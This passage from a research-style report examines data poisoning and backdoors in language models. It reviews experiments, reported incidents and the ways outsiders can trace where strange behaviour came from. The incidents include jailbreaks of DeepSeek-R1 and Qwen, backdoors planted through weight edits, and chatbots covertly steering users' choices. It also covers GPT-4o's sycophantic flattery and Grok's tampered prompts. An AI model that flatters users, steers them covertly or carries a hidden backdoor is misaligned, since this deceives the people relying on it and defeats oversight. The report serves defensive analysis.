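Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students with some paid programming experience. About 51% said they always or often trusted completion tools, but only 12% said the same about generation tools. Yet the developers in the laboratory accepted more bad code from the generation tool, so general scepticism may offer little protection. The survey respondents mostly worried about code that didn't work, and only three gave security as a reason for distrust. Of those who answered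 a follow-up question about poisoning attacks, 92% had been unfamiliar with them.

### A flaw rarely points to an attacker

The experiment measures how readily developers accept insecure code, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the problem is due to poisoning, because no group used a clean assistant and clean assistants write insecure code too. In an earlier test that Oh and colleagues cite, about 40% of the 1,689 programs GitHub Copilot generated for security-sensitive tasks had flaws. In the database task, nine of the ten developers without an assistant also made the mistake.

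Even a developer who spots a flaw therefore has little reason to suspect poisoning. Suppose one assistant in a thousand is poisoned, and a poisoned assistant produces a flaw in 90% of its answers while a clean assistant produces it in 40%. Seeing the flaw once raises the probability that the assistant is poisoned from 0.1% to only about 0.2%. Seeing it in ten out of ten independent answers would raise it to 77%, but answers from the same model are rarely independent, and a clean model prone to the flaw could also repeat it ten times.

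Coding tools have changed a lot since this study. Agents now edit many files at once and run the results, so developers have more code to review and fewer individual suggestions to accept or reject. Comparable studies with poisoned agents are hard to find, but recent work on ordinary assistants suggests the same weakness remains. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed programming tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot, and many didn't realise their final code was insecure.

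*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers based on interviews and observed coding sessions, reports that assistants write plausible but insecure code unless told to include security measures. This makes a poisoned assistant harder to notice, since its flaws look like the ones developers already expect from a clean one.

Users can scan generated code for security flaws without knowing the trigger. The flaws in Oh and colleagues' experiment are all well-known types, so a scanner has a good chance of finding them. An unusual flaw in the logic of one company's software would be harder to catch.

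### False medical answers

Users can't check a medical answer as quickly as they can check code by running it. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment on medical data poisoning in Nature Medicine. According to TechSpot, they altered copies of The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. They chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on these copies gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

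When the team then cut the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an attack on this scale in which 2,000 false articles replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens. Instruction tuning didn't solve the problem here, though it nearly removed the brand bias in Graf and colleagues' models.

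Clean models also make medical mistakes, so the 7% figure doesn't show how much harm the poison added. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Even if that means 4.8 more harmful answers in every hundred, someone who asks ten questions has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. A patient who does see one must recognise it as false, and even then can't tell it from the model's ordinary errors.

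Standard tests didn't reveal the damage either. TechSpot quotes the team as saying that the poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, calls this result unexpected. One possible explanation is that the misinformation affected too few questions to change the scores noticeably. If it bears on 2% of a benchmark's questions and makes the model get a quarter of those wrong, the score falls by half a percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of around 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a fall that small couldn't be distinguished from chance variation.

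A hospital can do better by testing the subjects where a false answer would be most dangerous. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends testing for planted misinformation and comparing a model's answers with medical knowledge bases, because benchmark scores can't be the main sign of safety.

### Checking answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues built a checker that picks out medical terms in a model's answers and compares the statements containing them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. According to NYU Langone, the checker caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models in a simulation. It works with any model, runs on consumer hardware and takes almost no time, so an operator could check every answer before a patient reads it.

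Artsi and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.7% for the checker. This score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The checker had a recall of 91.9% and an implied precision of about 80% in the test. If half the statements in the test were harmful, it must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. As with the other detectors, precision would fall where real cases are rare. With the same error rates and one harmful statement in a hundred, the checker would raise about 25 false alarms for every harmful statement it caught.

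Unlike most of the detectors in earlier sections, the checker needs no suspected trigger or clean reference model, because it compares answers with an independent knowledge graph. But someone has to keep the graph accurate, and according to TechSpot, even curated medical databases contain outdated treatments. The checker also can't distinguish planted misinformation from an ordinary mistake, although a patient mainly needs to know that the answer is wrong.

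### Why a strange test score needs a comparison

Standard tests may sometimes reveal poisoning by accident. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with the matching clean ones on four general benchmarks. The average scores differed by no more than about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to ten points. They fell in models with a backdoor against refusals and rose in models that had learned to be negative in general or about one person.

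Hughes and colleagues conclude that defenders can detect tampering through basic monitoring of test scores. That works only for someone who knows what a clean model would score. A company that downloads a model and measures 60% on TruthfulQA can't tell whether a clean version would have scored 50% or 60%. The original chat model's score is a poor substitute because harmless fine-tuning can change the result too. This is why the experiment used matched clean models, which Hughes and colleagues assume a real defender doesn't have.

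A model poisoned to speak badly of someone may score higher on TruthfulQA, and a buyer would probably take that for an improvement. The change in score may also be smaller when poison makes up less of the training data than the 10% usual in these models.

An operator who fine-tunes a model on examples from an outside contractor can check for poisoning more easily than an end user, because they can train a second copy without those examples and compare the scores. But the contractor's harmless examples could also change the scores, so the operator would still have to inspect the examples.

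### Slanted advice and hidden advertising

Several experiments have tested whether people notice when a chatbot favours a product or a political position. The researchers steered the models with hidden instructions rather than by poisoning their data, so the results only concern what people perceive. The experiments don't show how strong a poisoned bias would be or how it would appear in an answer.

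The largest study is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, all participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias.

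| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | About 12% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | About 10% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The two approximate figures come from dividing each group's overall detection score by the accuracy of those who reported bias. They show how often people become suspicious without any active persuasion. Suspicion was only about five percentage points more common with the covert promoter than with the neutral chatbot, so a single user's complaint would be weak evidence that a chatbot is slanted. The neutral chatbot was not entirely unbiased, because it put the sponsored books first.

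Most participants did not notice the covert promotion. Those who did were fairly good at identifying the favoured books, and on average 68% of the books they named were sponsored. When the researchers warned another group about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, more people identified those books correctly, but 55.5% still chose one.

The models relied heavily on making other books look worse, either by adding caveats or by giving them short, flat descriptions. Both tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did, though this is a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. Even the covert promoter wrote an average of 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Few readers would notice this difference in one conversation, but an operator could find it by counting words across thousands of logged answers.

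People did better in a simpler task. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 steer shoppers towards one of two products. About 61% noticed, perhaps because a push is more obvious when there are only two options. But the study compared steering in opposite directions, so it doesn't show how many people would have suspected a neutral assistant. About 36% of all participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The effect was weaker among those who had noticed the steering, but still significant.

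Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested a chatbot that put product placements in its answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. Many saw that the chatbot mentioned products but didn't recognise this as advertising. Participants also rated answers with undisclosed advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any, so a user who judges a chatbot by how helpful it seems could prefer a slanted one.

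Some participants questioned the chatbot about the advertisements. Questioning is less likely to work on a poisoned model, because it has no hidden instructions to repeat.

Recognising a political slant may not cancel its effect either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies and a city budget with a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Both groups moved towards the biased models' positions, often against their own party's usual views. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points. People who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

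The neutral model unexpectedly shifted opinions too, moving both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on policies that liberals usually support. A user who compares a suspect chatbot with an apparently neutral one may therefore be comparing two models with different slants.

A bias from poisoned web pages would probably be harder to notice than the ones in these experiments. The models in the experiments had hidden instructions to persuade or take a side, whereas Graf and colleagues' largest model leaned by only 2.6 points after instruction tuning. But participants in the book experiment typically finished in about 11 minutes, and someone who uses the same chatbot for months has more chances to see a pattern if they keep asking about the same subject.

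### Finding what an answer leaves out

A missing option is much easier to confirm than a slight lean. Suppose a clean model mentions a certain treatment in 90% of its answers about a disease, and a poisoned one mentions it in 30%. By the formula for comparing two rates, about seven answers from each model are enough to tell them apart, while a lean of one or two percentage points would take thousands.

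To notice that an answer omits a treatment, the user has to know that the treatment exists. A doctor may notice the omission at once, but the answer looks complete to a patient. Alber and colleagues' checker wouldn't help, because it examines only the statements in an answer.

A patient can ask two chatbots to list all the usual treatments for a condition, then ask each about any treatment that only the other mentioned. This takes a few minutes, and the patient doesn't need to know any of the treatments beforehand. Most differences will be harmless, and the method fails if both models learned from the same poisoned pages. But when the lists differ, the patient can ask a doctor whether the missing treatment matters.

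## Reported cases in deployed systems

Researchers running an experiment know which models they have poisoned, but outsiders who see a deployed model behave strangely have to work out the cause or rely on the company's explanation. Most reported cases therefore have good evidence of the strange behaviour but much weaker evidence of its cause.

### A jailbreak attributed to DeepSeek's training data

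In January 2025, users discovered a short prompt that made DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, drop its safety rules. The prompt referred to Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who publishes his methods online, and relied on the model to supply the technique, which the prompt didn't explain.

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that the prompt worked without a live internet connection, so R1 could not have been reading Pliny's instructions on the web. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The timing also fitted a prediction from July 2024, when Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, suggested that text planted in public datasets would take about six months to affect new models.

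The offline test is good evidence that the behaviour came from the weights, but it doesn't show which training text produced it. R1 could have learned who Pliny is from news stories and social media posts without training on his repository. It might also have responded the same way to any request to imitate a "liberated" AI. Trying the prompt with an invented name would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no such test. They also provide no training records and no reply from DeepSeek.

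Even if the repository was in the training data, DeepSeek may have collected it along with the rest of the public web. It is also unclear how long the behaviour lasted. DeepSeek could have blocked the prompt in its own app, but copies of R1 that people had already downloaded would not have changed.

At about the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reported that some observers called this training-data poisoning too. But Pliny had said that the model's search tool found instructions he had put on the web months earlier. The model read them while answering, so it didn't need to have trained on them. Someone watching both conversations would have had trouble telling the causes apart, because in each a short prompt made the model drop its rules.

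### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a subtler problem in R1, which the American security company found by testing for it. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to the system prompt about whom the model was working for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, making 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the security of the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

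Without added details, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

That single comparison is weak evidence. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so if the baseline also came from 250, the gap amounts to about 20 programs. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the words with significant effects included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Chance effects would be no more likely for subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government than for others.

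R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the refusals.

A user would notice the refusals at once, but probably not the insecure code. By the formula for comparing two rates, distinguishing insecure-code rates of 19% and 27.2% takes about 410 programs with the word and 410 without it. At 20 prompts a day, that would take 41 days, and somebody would have to check every program for security flaws. R1 had been public for ten months when CrowdStrike published its results. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, which suggests that a similar effect from an unexpected word could have gone unnoticed for longer.

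The behaviour resembles a backdoor, with the political words as the trigger and insecure code as the payload, but nobody has shown that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which affected its work for them. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. The insecure code would then be a side effect of training data that DeepSeek chose itself. DeepSeek had not responded when Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* covered the tests.

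### Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The best-known case that people describe as poisoning involves Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

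Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The test covered 15 stories dating from April 2022 to February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no clear answer in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

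Those citations suggest that the chatbots found the falsehoods through web search. A chatbot that links to a recent article has most likely just retrieved it, and Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. A falsehood retrieved this way can reach a user without having been in the training data.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the ordinary web versions of four chatbots in April 2025. They entered 13 prompts into each chatbot in four separate runs in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda treated the claims as unverified or disputed.

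The gap between 33% and 5% is probably due largely to the prompts and scoring. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, the Pravda citations came almost entirely from very specific questions about details that mainstream news hadn't covered. They attribute these citations to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information in search results, and find little evidence that Russia had successfully manipulated the models.

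Data voids are a plausible explanation for the citations, but the test cannot rule out that training also had an effect. Alyukov and colleagues expected a manipulated model to cite Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts. There is reason to doubt this, because the poisoned text in Graf and colleagues' experiment affected answers on one narrow subject. Only four of the answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had another basis. Fourteen of the 21 came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Microsoft's Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations. Gemini may have relied on other web pages, learned the claims in training, or accepted what the question assumed.

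The propaganda also had no clear beginning or end for a user to notice. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes NewsGuard's audit as expanding on findings from the year before, and the chatbots were still citing the sites when Alyukov and colleagues ran their tests.

### Propaganda in the training data itself

A year later, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined the training route more directly. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from Pravda's English-language site. The archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

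Filtering can remove archived text before a model is trained on it, as Graf and colleagues' estimates showed, so DFRLab looked for text that a model had memorised. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, the opening of a known article and checked whether the model completed the rest. The model's knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

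Success varied widely. DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the operation's pages. A Chinese network called Glassbridge built many of its websites so that the text appeared only after a browser ran the page's code. Common Crawl doesn't run that code, so it archived empty pages.

The RT result is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in Meta's training data. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would present the story as true, since a model can reproduce text even if later training has made it likely to dispute the claims in that text. RT may also have written the article only for human readers.

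DFRLab says the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, which seems too confident. If all 40,000 pages had been in a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion, they would have made up 0.002% of it. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their training tokens, 50 times that share, and the resulting bias nearly disappeared after instruction tuning. DFRLab also cites Souly and colleagues, who needed only 250 poisoned documents, but those documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is much easier than changing its answers about a war. The risk is greater for obscure stories, where Pravda may have written most of the existing text.

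### Failures that users noticed quickly

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, soon began posting racist and otherwise offensive messages, so users could see that something was wrong without specialist tests. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

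Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as an example of data poisoning, but Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* reports that many people believed Tay repeated phrases when users told it to "repeat after me" and also added those phrases to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase on command requires no learning, so only the second effect would count as poisoning. To demonstrate poisoning, someone would have had to show Tay later using a planted phrase with people who had never supplied it.

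The cause of OpenAI's sycophancy problem in April 2025 is much better documented. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), users soon noticed the excessive flattery. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

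OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also from OpenAI, gives more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

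The training data contributed here, and the result affected every user, as always-on poisoning would. But OpenAI's account involves no attacker. Users who clicked thumbs-up were giving their honest opinion, and OpenAI decided how much weight to give it.

OpenAI's own checks had missed the sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, though measuring whether people like a model's answers is a poor way to detect flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

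Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed even more conspicuously on May 14, 2025, when for a few hours it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

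According to xAI, the training data had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, and that it later published Grok's system prompts. It adds that xAI had not said whether the May prompt change explained a separate reply that week in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll, so the two incidents may have had different causes.

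Prompts and training data can also act together. In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of the chatbot's instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. He said this was unsurprising because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Removing an instruction may stop the behaviour but leave the model able to produce it under a different one.

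None of these three failures was a hidden backdoor. They appeared in ordinary conversations with many people, so users could compare examples and complain publicly. ChatGPT users could also compare the model's behaviour with what they remembered from a few days earlier, unless they had only started using it that weekend.

### No confirmed backdoor attack in 2026

Public reporting from 2026 seems to contain no confirmed case of an attacker using training data to plant a hidden backdoor in a deployed model. Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (September 2025) likewise said there was no confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public. That claim comes from a security firm's blog, and no authoritative register of incidents seems to exist.

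People often cite demonstrations as if they were incidents. The title of Barracuda's post, for example, refers to a demonstration from 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the original developer's name. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

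People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Huynh believed most of these people knew about the demonstration. He and Hardouin had changed the model's weights directly, without poisoning any training data.

In July 2026, TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer in Manchester, had poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. In November, Microsoft researchers showed that they could plant a backdoor in an AI agent by editing about ten rarely active neurons. The trigger could be as ordinary as the start of 2027. *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) and *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) both reported that Microsoft had not seen attackers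 use this technique. This does not rule out attacks that Microsoft did not see or that used other techniques.

Attackers have used AI models as bait for ordinary malware. In May 2026, investigators exposed a fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face that installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. It had recorded about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers may have inflated the number, according to AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries*. The following month, a worm spread through dozens of Microsoft's code repositories to steal passwords and keys from AI coding tools, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. Investigators can confirm such attacks by reading the malicious code, but they cannot confirm a backdoor in a model's weights this way.

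### Why hidden backdoors leave few reports

Reported cases are a biased sample of actual poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. A case becomes public only if somebody other than the attacker encounters the payload, recognises it as a problem and reports it. It counts as confirmed poisoning only if somebody also traces it to the training data. These steps are all less likely when the attacker hides the backdoor well.

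A rough calculation shows how little the absence of confirmed cases proves. If each backdoor independently has a probability r of becoming a confirmed public case, the probability that N backdoors produce none is

(1 − r)ᴺ

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody notices a given backdoor, and then a 10% chance that anyone traces it to poisoned data. Each backdoor would then have a 1% chance of becoming a confirmed case, and 300 backdoors would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. If each had a 50% chance instead, five backdoors would have only a 3% chance of producing none. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against many crude, conspicuous attacks, but very weak evidence against well-hidden ones. It also doesn't show that hidden backdoors are common, because there would be no confirmed cases if there were no backdoors.

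Even an obvious attack may not be reported as poisoning. If a poisoned model suddenly started producing gibberish, users would notice, but the developer might restore an older version and call the problem a bug. A developer who found poisoned text before release could delete it without telling anyone.

The cases that specialists find also depend on where they look. CrowdStrike tested a Chinese model with words that it expected the Chinese government to dislike, and NewsGuard tested chatbots with Russian stories that it already knew to be false. Neither investigation would have revealed a hidden preference for a car brand or a small company's product. Well-known poisoning attempts probably attract more scrutiny than quiet ones. The activists described in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, who want to make chatbots useless, publicise both their aim and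 the payload to look for.

### Narrowing down the cause from outside

An outsider who has found a strange answer can still rule out many explanations. The checks below assume that the behaviour is repeatable. A user can test this by saving the exact prompt and trying it several times in new conversations, with saved memories and personal instructions turned off. If the answer never comes back, it may have been an ordinary error or a result of something earlier in the original conversation.

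| Check | If the behaviour disappears | If the behaviour remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | A retrieved page probably contributed | Pages on the live web are an unlikely cause |
| Run the same weights on another host, without the first host's instructions | The first host's instructions, filters or software probably contributed | The cause is probably in the weights |
| Try an earlier version | A later update probably introduced it | It predates that update |
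| Change one word of the prompt at a time | That word matters in this prompt | That word is not necessary |

Turning off web search should have stopped Pliny's jailbreak of Qwen, which depended on pages he had put online, but not his jailbreak of R1, which reportedly worked offline. The same check would show whether a chatbot still repeats a claim from a Pravda story when it can't look it up. Alyukov and colleagues tested the chatbots as people ordinarily use them, so their results don't show whether repeated claims came from training data or web search. The search button in a chat app may not disable every tool, so running a downloaded copy of the model on a disconnected computer is a more reliable test.

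Running a model's weights on another host removes the operator's hidden instructions. This would have been the most useful check for Grok, and CrowdStrike did it with R1. The tester should check that the new host is running the same model, which the statistical tests of model identity can help confirm, and that it doesn't add its own default system prompt. For a model without public weights, the best substitute is often the developer's API, which may leave out the chat app's instructions and memory. The developer can still add instructions that an API customer doesn't see.

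A behaviour that persists when the model runs on another host could still come from the developer's deliberate choices, ordinary patterns in clean data or a side effect of training, rather than from poisoning. Users can also mistake an effect of training for an effect of the system prompt. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, although it believed that the cause was in training. An outsider who saw the flattery fade could easily have blamed the old prompt.

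If an API offers dated versions of a model, a tester can find out when a behaviour appeared by sending each version the same prompts with the same settings. This would have traced the GPT-4o problem to the April update, but not to the thumbs-up signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Comparing a chat model with its base model can show whether post-training introduced the behaviour, but base models often respond so differently that the comparison is difficult.

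Testing related models can also help show where a bias came from. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's. It may have learned them from those answers, or the Llama model may already have had them. Running the same tests on the original Llama would help show which.

Changing one word at a time identifies what triggers the behaviour, provided that the tester includes harmless controls. Replacing "Tibet" with the name of another remote region would test whether the politics matters or any unusual location has the same effect. Controls are needed to rule out false leads such as Tushard's in the Jane Street contest, where "Hello." had the same effect as the suspected trigger. Replacing single words does not identify triggers that need several words together or depend on style.

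These checks take a few minutes when the behaviour appears in nearly every answer, as Grok's did. Each comparison takes hundreds of answers when the difference is as small as the one in R1's code, so a user who changes ten words one at a time needs thousands.

An outsider can gather more evidence by testing for memorised text. To examine the claim about R1, someone could give its base model the opening lines of a file from Pliny's repository and check whether it continues the text word for word, as DFRLab did with the RT article. A long exact continuation would suggest that the file, or a copy, was in the training data, but it wouldn't show that the file caused the jailbreak. A failed test would be only weak evidence that the file was absent, because models don't memorise most of their training data.

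To show that poisoning caused a behaviour, an investigator has to find the training text that produced it and establish that an attacker put it there. The most convincing test is to retrain the model without that text and see whether the behaviour disappears. Normally only the developer has the data, the records of its origin and the means to retrain. The audit team that had only API access to Marks and colleagues' model faced the same obstacle. It could list the model's strange habits but could not find what connected them.

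Developers may not be able to identify the cause from their records either. OpenAI knew which changes had gone into its April update and had the previous version for comparison. A week after the release, it still called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed.
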